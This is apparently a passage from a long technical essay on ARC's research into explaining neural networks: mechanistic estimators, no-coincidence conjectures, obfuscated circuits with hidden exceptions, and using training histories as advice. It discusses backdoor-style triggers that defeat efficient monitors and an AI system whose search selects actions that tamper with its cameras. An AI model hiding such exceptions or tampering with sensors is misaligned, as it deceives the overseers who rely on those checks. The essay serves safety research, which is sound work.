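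G must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC illustrates with an example but doesn't define. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must output an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because it has found no structural reason why the other inputs should behave like those 100. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects some π to explain why.

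ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that understanding a network's structure should never leave one worse off than testing it blindly. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, while a simple structural estimate is 50 per cent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 samples. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, π can include this fact, and G can then get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

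Obfuscation doesn't seem to be an obstacle to this version of the principle. G doesn't have to verify its advice, so π can contain the original program and an explanation of it, and G can analyse those instead of the obfuscated code. Hidden exceptions don't seem to be an obstacle either. The circuit E from the earlier argument outputs 0 on about one input in 2¹²⁸, so the variance of its output is about 2⁻¹²⁸. An estimator that ignores the exception and returns 1 has a squared error of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, well within the permitted ε² × 2⁻¹²⁸ for any realistic ε. If ε² were below 2⁻¹²⁸, G would have time to try every input. An estimator can therefore satisfy the principle and still miss the rare exceptions that sampling misses. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

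ARC lets the estimator G trust its advice, even though much of the argument about obfuscation depends on checking explanations. ARC defends this with the case of someone who searches through a huge number of weight settings and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. That average is due to luck and selection, which G can't confirm by looking at the weights. If the advice had to be verifiable, ARC would multiply G's time limit by the number of bits in θ to make up for the selection, but it doesn't expect that to be practical.

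The principle requires only that suitable advice exist. ARC also has a version, covered in the next section, in which an algorithm produces the advice by tracking the network's training.

### Estimates for random networks

The average-case version of the principle uses no advice. ARC states it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* as the claim that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that at least matches sampling on average over networks with random weights. This version excludes obfuscated networks because random weights almost never produce one, so even large errors on them barely change an estimator's average error.

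ARC has proved a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights over normally distributed inputs. They calculate a statistical summary of each layer's activity from the summary of the layer before, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants, which start with means and covariances and continue with quantities that measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. Including more cumulants takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

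For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues' best algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its total input and that ε² is at most of order 1/n². They also tested networks of width 256 with ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the same amount of computation, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants.

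The advantage is greatest for rare events. In another test, the final neuron produced a 1 only if its total input exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have recorded no events.

This is good evidence that reading weights can beat running a network, but only for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this took slightly more computation than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. They think estimators for trained or maliciously chosen networks will probably need a record of how the network was trained or chosen.

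### No-coincidence conjectures for networks

Dunbar and Aaronson try to adapt the no-coincidence conjecture from reversible circuits to neural networks. A property can only be an outrageous coincidence if random networks behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. They find that, with suitably scaled weights and inputs, very wide, deep networks behave this way exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero, meets this condition. ReLU averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it meets the condition only if one subtracts that amount.

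The reason is how correlations between the signals from different inputs change from layer to layer. If two inputs produce uncorrelated signals in the first layer of a ReLU network, the correlation rises to 0.32 in the next layer, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so both inputs tend to push that layer in the same direction. The correlation then rises to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 in the following layers and continues towards 1. A deep ReLU network with random weights therefore gives almost the same output on nearly all inputs, apart from scale. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and eventually shrinks by about 27 per cent at each layer.

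This result is weaker than the one for reversible circuits. It relies on an approximation for wide networks, and it shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in the width. Dunbar and Aaronson note that an exponentially small dependence, which random reversible circuits have, may require exponentially wide networks.

They also conjecture that there is a verifier for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The supposed coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. As printed, this property isn't rare. Each input has about one chance in 2ⁿ of giving such an output, so we would expect one such input per network on average, and about 37 per cent of random networks would have none. The verifier can't accept all of those networks and also reject 99 per cent of random networks. Checking only half of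 the output positions would repair the conjecture. With n = 20, there would be about a million inputs with one chance in 1,024 each, as in ARC's example with n = 10.

A comment under ARC's post sketches a version of the conjecture for transformers, the networks behind current language models. It starts from a random process that generates text with some regularity. The coincidence is a transformer's low average loss when predicting this text. Under the conjecture, every transformer with this property has a short explanation that V accepts, and 99 per cent of all transformers have none.

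This is much closer to what ARC wants to explain, but V may not need the explanation. The commenter is right that V can't settle the matter by testing a transformer on a small, fixed set of texts, since the average loss could be low even if the loss on those texts is high. But if the process can generate text efficiently, V could use a larger, pseudorandomly chosen set. Under widely believed assumptions about pseudorandomness, this would give a good estimate of the average loss for every transformer, as long as no single text can contribute an enormous loss. Sampling can measure low average loss whether or not a transformer is obfuscated. The matching sampling principle avoids this problem by limiting the estimator's time and requiring it to be mechanistic.

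### From random weights to trained ones

Random weights almost never give a low loss, so a trained network is about as unusual as an obfuscated one. A guarantee that holds on average over random weights therefore does not cover the networks people use.

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by ARC, describes partial progress on an intermediate case, a network with a very wide hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and whose second-layer weights can be anything. Someone could choose the second layer so that the high-order cumulants matter most, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones would then fail. ARC's solution is to provide the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the network as advice, which fits into π if the hidden layer is wide enough. At the time of the post, ARC had not yet found a fast enough way to turn those coefficients into an estimate in all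 the cases it wanted to cover.

For networks in general, ARC suggests using compression. If a network's structure would mislead an estimator designed for random weights, understanding that structure should allow a shorter description of the network. Once the description is as short as possible, what remains should look random, and an average-case estimator might work on it. ARC requires that the network be quick to rebuild from its description. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a related idea, which is to treat unusual weights as typical weights from some other distribution. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

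For obfuscated networks, this approach would depend heavily on the source of the advice. The original network and the obfuscator's random choices completely describe the obfuscated network, and this description may be much shorter if a pseudorandom generator supplied those choices from a short seed. But rebuilding the network requires rerunning the obfuscator, which may be too slow for ARC's purposes, and no efficient algorithm can be relied on to recover the description from the finished weights.

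The table compares what each conjecture covers and how it treats obfuscated programs.

| Conjecture | What it claims | Which circuits or networks | What happens to an obfuscated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | Every circuit with property P has a short explanation that V accepts, and 99% of random circuits have none | All reversible circuits with the property | The record of the obfuscation can serve as the explanation, but finding it may be infeasible. V may accept circuits with hidden exceptions |
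| Dunbar and Aaronson's version | The same, for a property of the signs of the outputs | Wide tanh networks | The same |
| Transformer version | Every transformer with low average loss has a short explanation, and 99% of transformers have none | All transformers with low loss on a given source of text | V can probably confirm the low loss by sampling, without an explanation |
| Matching sampling principle, with advice | Given suitable advice, an estimator is at least as accurate as sampling at equal cost | Every setting of the weights | The original program can serve as advice. The estimator may miss hidden exceptions |
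| Matching sampling principle, average case | An estimator matches sampling without advice | Random weights, on average | No guarantee, and none for trained networks either |

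## Whether the training history can supply the missing explanation

Someone who receives an obfuscated program has only the finished code, but whoever obfuscated it also has the original program and every random choice made during obfuscation, so they can explain the result without any search. ARC wants the same advantage with neural networks, so it plans to build the explanation while the network trains. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, argued for this in 2022 without mentioning obfuscation, but obfuscation has since become one of ARC's main reasons for wanting to watch training.

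### A defender with the key

The attack that defeats every efficient monitor in the detection game relies on a secret key k. A defender who had k could compute the correct output F_k(x) and compare it with the program's output. A mismatch would mean that x is the trigger, even if the program were obfuscated. ARC suggests that information about how a network was trained might help a defender in the same way, perhaps even in the worst case.

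The analogy is loose because the key is a short string that gives the right answer on every input, while a training history is enormous and may contain nothing as short and reliable.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives iO as the reason for watching training. ARC plans to note each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights and convert it into advice for an estimator of the kind the matching sampling principle describes. The estimator would then predict, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic, and the developer would keep training the network until that estimate was acceptably small.

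Local mixing, Canetti and colleagues' method of obfuscating a circuit through many small changes, shows how much it can help to observe the process. Someone who watches every change can see that it preserves what the circuit computes, and could recover the original by undoing the changes in reverse order. If the method is secure, someone who sees only the final circuit may have no feasible way to recover the original.

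However, local mixing never changes what the circuit computes, so an explanation of the original circuit stays valid throughout. Training starts from random weights, which do nothing worth explaining, and changes the network's behaviour at almost every step. An observer of training therefore has to keep finding new explanations.

### Searching for the model and the explanation together

Christiano's 2022 argument is about how hard it is to find explanations. He assumes that ARC already has a formal definition of an explanation and an efficient way to check one, so finding a good explanation becomes a search with a measurable goal.

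ARC starts from the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so we might hope that 175 billion parameters are enough to explain why it treats "happy" and "smile" as related.

The argument is simplest for exhaustive search. Suppose a tiny model has 20 bits of weights, and someone finds a good setting by trying all roughly one million possibilities. If some 20-bit string explains the model, trying every 20-bit string will find it, and this takes about as long as finding the model did, provided that checking an explanation is about as fast as testing a model. But if the shortest explanation has 40 bits, there are about a trillion strings to try.

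Real training proceeds in small steps, so Christiano next considered local search, which repeatedly tries small random changes to the model and keeps those that reduce the loss. Here the condition has to hold at every step. Updating a good explanation of the current model to explain the next one must require no larger a change than the change to the model. If each step selects one of a million possible changes to the model, a suitable update to the explanation should be among a similar number of possibilities.

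The argument works only if structure becomes explainable about as fast as it forms, which is a much stronger requirement than having a short explanation at the end. Suppose training takes 100 steps and each step settles 20 bits of the model. The first 99 steps produce nothing that anyone can explain separately, and the last one makes everything work together. The final explanation might be only 2,000 bits long, the same as the model, but the explainer would have to find all 2,000 bits at once, among 2²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

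Networks actually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust all the weights at once to reduce the loss. Christiano found it very plausible that an argument covering local search would extend to gradient descent, though he didn't give one. The explainer would at least need a measure of quality that gives a slightly better explanation a slightly better score, so that gradient descent can follow it.

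### The glider

Christiano gave a counterexample to his own starting assumption from the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses gliders as a simple substitute for objects, such as strawberries, in a model of real physics.

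Suppose sensors at two distant points, A and B, each fire on one step in 1,000. If they fired independently, B would fire at a given delay after A about once in a million steps. If this instead happens once in 10,000 steps, the coincidence needs an explanation, which might be gliders moving from A to B.

The rules of the game take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a correlation between sensors might depend on how a particular pattern of 250 cells behaves, so explaining it could take more bits than stating the rules. An explanation can therefore be larger than the model by any amount.

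To fix this problem, Christiano proposes searching by running the model. Gliders can produce a noticeable correlation only if they turn up often, in which case a search that simulates random cells will also find them. For example, if every cell is alive with probability one half, a 5 × 5 patch has about one chance in two million of containing a glider with an empty border. Many more gliders form later, as the random cells interact. If the explainer uses as much computation for the search as the model uses for its simulation, the explainer can find gliders about as quickly as they emerge. Christiano's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it.

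The repair works well for gliders because a glider fits in a 3 × 3 square and takes far fewer than 200 bits to describe. A specific pattern of 250 cells would appear by chance in only about one random patch in 10⁷⁵. If such a pattern affects the sensors, either the rules tend to build it, in which case the explainer would also find it by running them, or somebody put it there.

An obfuscated program is like a pattern that someone placed on a grid of cells. The pattern didn't emerge from random cells, and searching random cells won't find it. The explainer has to know how the pattern got onto the grid, and a training history is supposed to provide that information for a neural network.

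In 2022, Christiano said he had no strong argument that explanations can always be found efficiently, and no compelling counterexample either.

### A conjecture about training and explaining

*Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) turns the idea into a more precise conjecture. It describes training as an algorithm that takes a random seed s and produces weights θ. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choice of data at each step. According to the conjecture, every training algorithm has an "explaining" algorithm that takes the same seed and produces an explanation π in at most a constant multiple of the training time. Given π as advice, a mechanistic estimator G should meet the error bound from the matching sampling principle, averaged over the seed s as well as the context c. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice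 for avoiding a catastrophe.

Deliberate obfuscation doesn't refute this conjecture. Suppose the "training algorithm" writes a simple program, obfuscates it and outputs the result. The explaining algorithm has the same seed, so it can regenerate the simple program and give it to G as advice. It can do the same with the key of a punctured pseudorandom function, which also comes from the seed.

The guarantee would be most useful to developers who run their own training. G does not check the history it receives as advice, so a dishonest consultancy could give the bank from the earlier example a false history along with the false explanation. The bank could check the history by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but that would take as much computation as the original training.

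For the network with a very wide hidden layer described earlier, the task is to read the full transcript of the second layer's training and produce the advice in linear time. In 2025, ARC believed it could learn this advice alongside training.

ARC also proposes changing the game for detecting exceptions so that the defender can see the attacker's computation, as an analogy for watching training. The proposal doesn't specify the new rules, and nobody has shown that a polynomial-time defender would win.

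Taken literally, the change would make the game too easy for the defender. The attacker sees the trigger x* before constructing f*, so a full account of the attacker's work includes x*, and the defender would only have to check whether the given input is x*. In ordinary training, nobody writes down a trigger. A theorem about this game would be informative only if the attacker had to produce the exception through something like training, without first naming the input where it occurs.

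### What a complete history can leave out

A training history can contain all the information about a network and still be useless as an explanation. ARC discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without using human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the network. This description is very short, but using it means training AlphaZero again.

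ARC tentatively suggests providing a series of descriptions. The first would be the short program that takes as long to run as training. Each one after that would be longer but faster, until one is fast enough for an estimator to use. Nobody knows how to construct the intermediate descriptions. They would have to contain the results of training in a more useful form than the weights, and finding such a form is most of the original problem.

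Some facts about a program may also be missing from its history because nobody ever computed them. Dividing the first ten powers of 2 by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so every number from 1 to 10 appears exactly once. If a much larger prime p replaces 11 and a suitable number g replaces 2, each remainder h from 1 to p − 1 still comes from gˣ for exactly one exponent x in the same range. Finding x from h is the discrete logarithm problem again, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently on an ordinary computer.

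Suppose a procedure picks h at random and builds a circuit that outputs 0 if gˣ leaves the remainder h when divided by p, and 1 otherwise. The circuit has exactly one exception in that range. A complete history includes g, p, h and every random choice, but not the exceptional input, because the procedure never needed to find it. In contrast, the builder of the circuit E from the earlier argument picked the seed s first, so the history of E includes the exception.

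This gap is less worrying than it might appear. One can tell from the history that the circuit has exactly one exception, which is enough to estimate its average output. If nobody has computed x, nobody can sell it to the bank's customers. That could change if someone found an efficient way to solve the discrete logarithm problem, as a large quantum computer would.

### A number that passes for an unrecorded reason

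Training might also produce a network that relies on a coincidence without anyone, or any part of the training program, working out why it holds. Fermat's primality test provides a small example. It checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, and it wrongly passes 561 (3 × 11 × 17) for every a.

561 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17, gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. For any prime p, if a isn't a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Since a⁵⁶⁰ is a power of each of a², a¹⁰ and a¹⁶, it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561.

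ARC gives the general condition as p − 1 dividing n − 1 for every prime factor p of n. (The prime factors must also all be different. 9 fails the test even though its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8.) A prime meets the condition because its only prime factor is itself. Composite numbers that pass for every a, such as 561, are called Carmichael numbers.

Suppose a search for a large prime with some further property uses Fermat's test to recognise primes. If the property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may well select a Carmichael number n. Its history would list every candidate, every a and every remainder. It would not include the fact that p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p of n, because the search never looked for factors. ARC is concerned about an AI system that searches for actions after which its cameras should show that people are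 safe. That search might similarly select an action that tampers with the cameras, without recording how it differs from one that keeps people safe.

For Carmichael numbers, one can recover the missing reason afterwards. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, the only such numbers below n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. We can also use 67 to factorise 561, because 67 − 1 and 561 are both divisible by 33, and 561 = 33 × 17. The same method efficiently splits any Carmichael number into smaller factors.

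The remaining difficulty is how an explainer that knew only Fermat's test would find a better one. The better tests are more complicated, so learning one might be much harder than learning Fermat's test. To fit Christiano's argument, the improvement should add fewer parameters than the original test required. ARC imagines describing the improvement as an instruction to randomise certain parts of Fermat's test. This seems most plausible for a version of the AKS test, which replaces the number a with the expression a + X, where X is a variable. But ARC had not found such a description.

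An automatic method for improving Fermat's test would have to discover something mathematicians didn't know until the 1970s, and do so without using any facts about numbers. Christiano called this "a tall order". It was one reason he gave only about a 20 per cent chance to the hope, described earlier, that an efficient algorithm can always tell distinct mechanisms apart. He was also sceptical because the claim would cover every circuit, with implications from number theory to neural networks. And without a precise definition of "distinct", the lack of a counterexample wasn't strong evidence for the claim.

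If the claim fails for tampering, watching the training won't solve the problem. ARC points out that if no efficient algorithm can recognise tampering, a developer couldn't train a network to do it, even with perfect labels for every example. Developers would then have to rely on some other feature of tampering, for instance by making the cameras so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier.

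### Weights with no history

Companies often take an existing network, called a base model, and train it further. If nobody recorded how the base model was made, the available history covers only the later training.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised this problem in a 2025 series of posts about obstacles to ARC's agenda. ARC recommends the series to readers interested in objections to its plans. Matolcsi imagined ARC finishing its method and taking it to a company that was still building on a base model from 2024. He thought ARC's position was that this could make the method unusable, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

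The later part of the history would still explain how the network had changed since the base model. But if the base model had a hidden exception and further training did not change it, nothing in the later history would reveal it. A developer could train a new network to imitate the old one and record the process. The record would help explain the new network, but that network might behave differently from the old one on rare inputs.

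Even with planning, keeping everything would be expensive. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so saving them after each of a million updates would require two million terabytes. It is far cheaper to save the code, the data and the random seeds, and recompute the rest when needed. Recomputing requires another full training run, on hardware that rounds in exactly the same way each time. Parallel processors often don't, because they may add the same numbers in a different order.

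### Objections from a former insider

Matolcsi's main objection concerned what the explainer should try to explain. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But an explainer that gets credit for finding this explanation may spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which played no part in the network's behaviour. It could then use far more computation than training did and still not explain the parts of the network that matter for safety.

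If the explainer stops too early, it may treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data that needs no explanation. Matolcsi saw no plan for allocating effort so that the explainer stops neither too early nor too late. He also found it daunting that the explanation would have to start during pre-training, when the network only learns to predict text, and still be general enough to hold however later training changes the network.

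Another commenter replied that gradient descent already handles a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, but it learns to do both. If the explainer learned in parallel with the network, it could treat the same facts as basic. Matolcsi answered that this works for prediction because simple general rules improve predictions. An explainer would have to account for deception even where doing so made nothing simpler and did not affect the network's performance. That seems a valid objection to an explainer that decides for itself what is worth explaining.

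Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, basically agreed in 2025 that explaining everything was extremely ambitious. He thought the best reason to do the work was to reach a nearer goal, a formal theory of explanations that one could convincingly apply to neural networks. After further discussion, he conceded that ARC could not avoid the question of facts learned from data in any realistic application. He still expected that question to become more concrete once ARC knew what an explanation was.

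Christiano replied in 2026, after ARC had changed its approach. ARC no longer wants to decide which parts of a computation deserve an explanation. It now wants the single explanation described earlier, which covers all the structure the network has learned. This explanation leaves out unstructured details, because an estimator can work them out with more computing time when a question requires them.

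In his chess example, ARC thought in 2025 that it might have to accept the value of a queen as a brute fact. The worry was that one could then just as easily accept "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. ARC now expects to predict from a chess-playing network's mechanism how much less often it wins after losing its queen, and to predict this more accurately than by playing out games.

Facts about the data still enter the explanation separately, and ARC would prefer simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". A learner that favours simple facts should not adopt "this model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano acknowledged that a choice remains about which facts to learn. ARC's answer is to learn whatever facts are needed to predict the network's loss.

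This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because it no longer depends on guessing in advance where deception might be. Christiano said it also makes the task larger. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

### ARC's plans in August 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and planned to spend most of the next six months on this research. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the aim as finding explanations for how networks behave in training, using them to predict behaviour in new situations, and then training networks against those predictions. ARC was hiring someone to automate more of its research with AI. According to its website, ARC has started a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks, which have no training history to study.

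Christiano put the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. ARC would have to find explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling, all before AI systems made the researchers' own work obsolete. Matolcsi had put the chance at roughly zero in 2025, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent.

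One reader commented that the plan "Sounds like a bet on P=NP". Someone replied that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P and NP, which seems correct. Relying on a method that could explain any finished network from the network alone would be close to betting on P=NP. But ARC's explainer would also have the training history, and P ≠ NP doesn't obviously rule out finding an explanation with that extra information.

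ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. In the comments, it names as its next major milestone AlgZoo, a collection of small networks trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Nobody at ARC had fully explained one of these networks, which has 432 parameters. Christiano thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would know within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to drop any method whose compute grows faster with network size than training compute does.

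## Whether gradient descent could reach an obfuscated program

Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated construction, but they don't argue for this in detail. The natural argument is that gradient descent needs a slope to follow. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Cryptographic functions provide almost no slope. This is a strong reason to doubt that training could learn such functions, but a network might also compute an easy function in an obscure way, and ruling that out takes a different argument.

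### Parity and the missing signal

Parity is the standard example of a function without a slope. Given n bits and a secret subset of k of them, the parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the subset can compute the parity with k − 1 XOR gates. Slightly more than n correctly labelled examples are usually enough to find the subset, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination can solve the resulting system.

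Suppose the secret subset is bits 2, 5 and 7. The parity of any other subset, such as bits 2, 5 and 8, matches the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with two of the three bits right therefore scores no better than a guess with none, so a method that improves its guesses gradually can't use the scores to tell which guesses are closer.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a bound on the gradient. Suppose we pick the target function h at random from a set H of functions that are uncorrelated with each other, such as all 2ⁿ parities of n bits. For any network with any weights w,

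Var_h(gradient) ≤ G(w)²/|H|,

where |H| is the number of functions in H and G(w) measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights.

The reason is easiest to see for squared loss, where the gradient is an average over inputs of the network's error multiplied by the derivatives of its output. The target h affects the gradient only through its correlation with those derivatives. Because the functions in H are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations sum to at most G² over all of H, so their average is at most G²/|H|.

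For n = 30, H contains about a billion parities, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most about 1/33,000 of G. Estimating the gradient from random examples adds noise, and reducing the noise to that level takes roughly a billion examples. For n = 100, it takes about 10³⁰ examples. A larger network doesn't help, because the bound holds for every architecture. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer network on random parities, it did no better than guessing in any reasonable time once n reached about 30.

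This bound is closely related to the older theory of statistical queries. A statistical-query algorithm receives only averages over the data, each with a small error. Gradient descent on a whole dataset fits this description because a gradient is an average and computers round their results. Kearns proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn parities, and *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives this result as the classical explanation of why parities are hard to learn.

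Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that statistical-query bounds show only that each algorithm fails on some parity. An algorithm might still succeed on a particular one, such as the parity of all n bits. They showed that ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations, fail on every fixed parity above a minimum size. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

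The limit also depends on how coarsely the gradients are rounded. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that if the gradients are precise enough, gradient descent on a suitable model can match any method that learns from individual examples, even when each gradient is averaged over the whole dataset.

Extra precision doesn't help gradient descent learn cryptographic functions. If an efficient training method could learn to predict a pseudorandom function F_k on new inputs better than guessing, it would distinguish F_k from a truly random function, which no efficient algorithm can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar result for networks with two layers of threshold neurons. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can learn all such networks from examples, even if the method is allowed to output some other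 kind of program. The same work suggests that practical tasks are easier because they have structure that these constructions lack, such as smoothness or a small number of relevant features.

### Parities that networks do learn

Networks can learn a parity of k bits out of n when k is small. For three bits out of 30, there are 4,060 subsets, so identifying one takes about 12 bits of information. Statistical-query methods need on the order of nᵏ queries, here about 27,000. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that standard training comes close to this limit. They tried parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30 on a range of networks, including plain ones with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs.

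Accuracy usually stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose suddenly. Progress begins before that rise, because the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the start and these differences build up over many steps. If training were a blind search, it would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs it never did. For an idealised network, Barak, Edelman and colleagues proved that training steadily approaches the solution even though its error rate is at least 49 per cent for nearly all of that time.

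This is mildly good news for ARC's plan to explain networks as they train, because in these experiments the structure was forming in the weights long before it affected the loss. An observer who measured the right quantity could have followed it.

It does not make cryptographic parities learnable. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose k = 64 bits out of n = 128. Even for small k, the computation required rose faster than the simple formula predicts at larger n.

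In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied how such an obstacle appears during training. Their models are tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in a tree of simple multiplicative operations and can compute any logical formula that uses each variable once, including parity. They proved that if the network can represent the target exactly, then among solutions whose weights are as small as possible, there are no bad local minima, points where training could get stuck because every small change makes the loss worse.

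Training can instead stall at a very flat saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some direction. For the parity of n bits, a half-learned solution sits at a saddle of order at least n/2, so moving a small distance r away from it reduces the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2). With n = 100 and r = 0.1, r^(n/2) is 10⁻⁵⁰. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard functions produce similar saddles, but they have shown such saddles only for parity in their own models.

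The gradient can become informative again if the training data reveal intermediate steps. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input was a set of k images of sloping lines, and the network had to output the parity of the number of upward slopes. When they trained it on the final answer alone, it learned more slowly as k grew, and once k was large enough it failed to learn even with 20,000 steps. When they also trained it to classify each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

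The missing-signal argument is therefore strongest when the training data contains only a function's inputs and outputs. A language model trained on an encryption textbook gets much more information about how encryption works, although the textbook won't contain anyone's secret key.

### Easy functions in obscure code

A network could still compute an easy function in an obscure way. The circuit K from the hidden-exception argument always outputs 1, and few functions are easier to learn. A loss that depends only on outputs is the same for K and its obfuscated version O(K), so it doesn't steer training toward the readable one.

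The loss doesn't favor the obfuscated version either. The known obfuscators rely on elaborate cryptographic machinery, and gradient descent would have to assemble all of it before any of it reduced the loss. Training would also almost certainly never encounter the secret input of the circuit E, so it would not remove the exception, but the loss would not favor building the pseudorandom generator that hides it.

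This makes it very unlikely that training would produce the output of a cryptographic obfuscator by accident, but it is much weaker evidence that training would avoid networks that are tangled in ordinary ways. If most of the networks that compute some function are tangled, a training procedure that doesn't favor any of them will usually produce a tangled one, without any special machinery.

### A circuit drawn at random

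An idealised obfuscator U takes a circuit C, lists every circuit of a given size that computes the same function, and picks one uniformly at random. Given a circuit for long multiplication or one of equal size for Karatsuba's method, U picks from the same list in the same way. Even an observer with unlimited time could therefore only guess which one U was given. Goldwasser and Rothblum's theorem doesn't rule out U, because the theorem covers only efficient obfuscators and U takes exponential time.

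However, U is not guaranteed to hide exceptions. The proof that O(K) and O(E) are indistinguishable relies on a test that runs the obfuscator. If obfuscation takes exponential time, so does this test, and an exponential-time test can break the pseudorandom generator without contradicting the assumption that the generator is secure. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their own proof, which needs a polynomial-time obfuscator.

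A simple example shows that U can fail. Suppose each gate can be any of the 16 functions of two bits, one of which always outputs 1. About one circuit in 16 ends in that gate and so always outputs 1. These circuits therefore make up at least a sixteenth of those that U might return for K. U never returns one of them for E, because E sometimes outputs 0. An inspector who looks only at the last gate can therefore distinguish U(K) from U(E) with an advantage of at least 1/16, which is far from negligible.

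The example also shows that a new circuit can hide the original mechanism and still be easy to understand. A circuit that ends in a gate stuck at 1 has an obvious explanation, no matter which circuit U started from. If training resembles a draw of this kind, the trained network will probably be about as easy or hard to understand as the typical circuit on the list.

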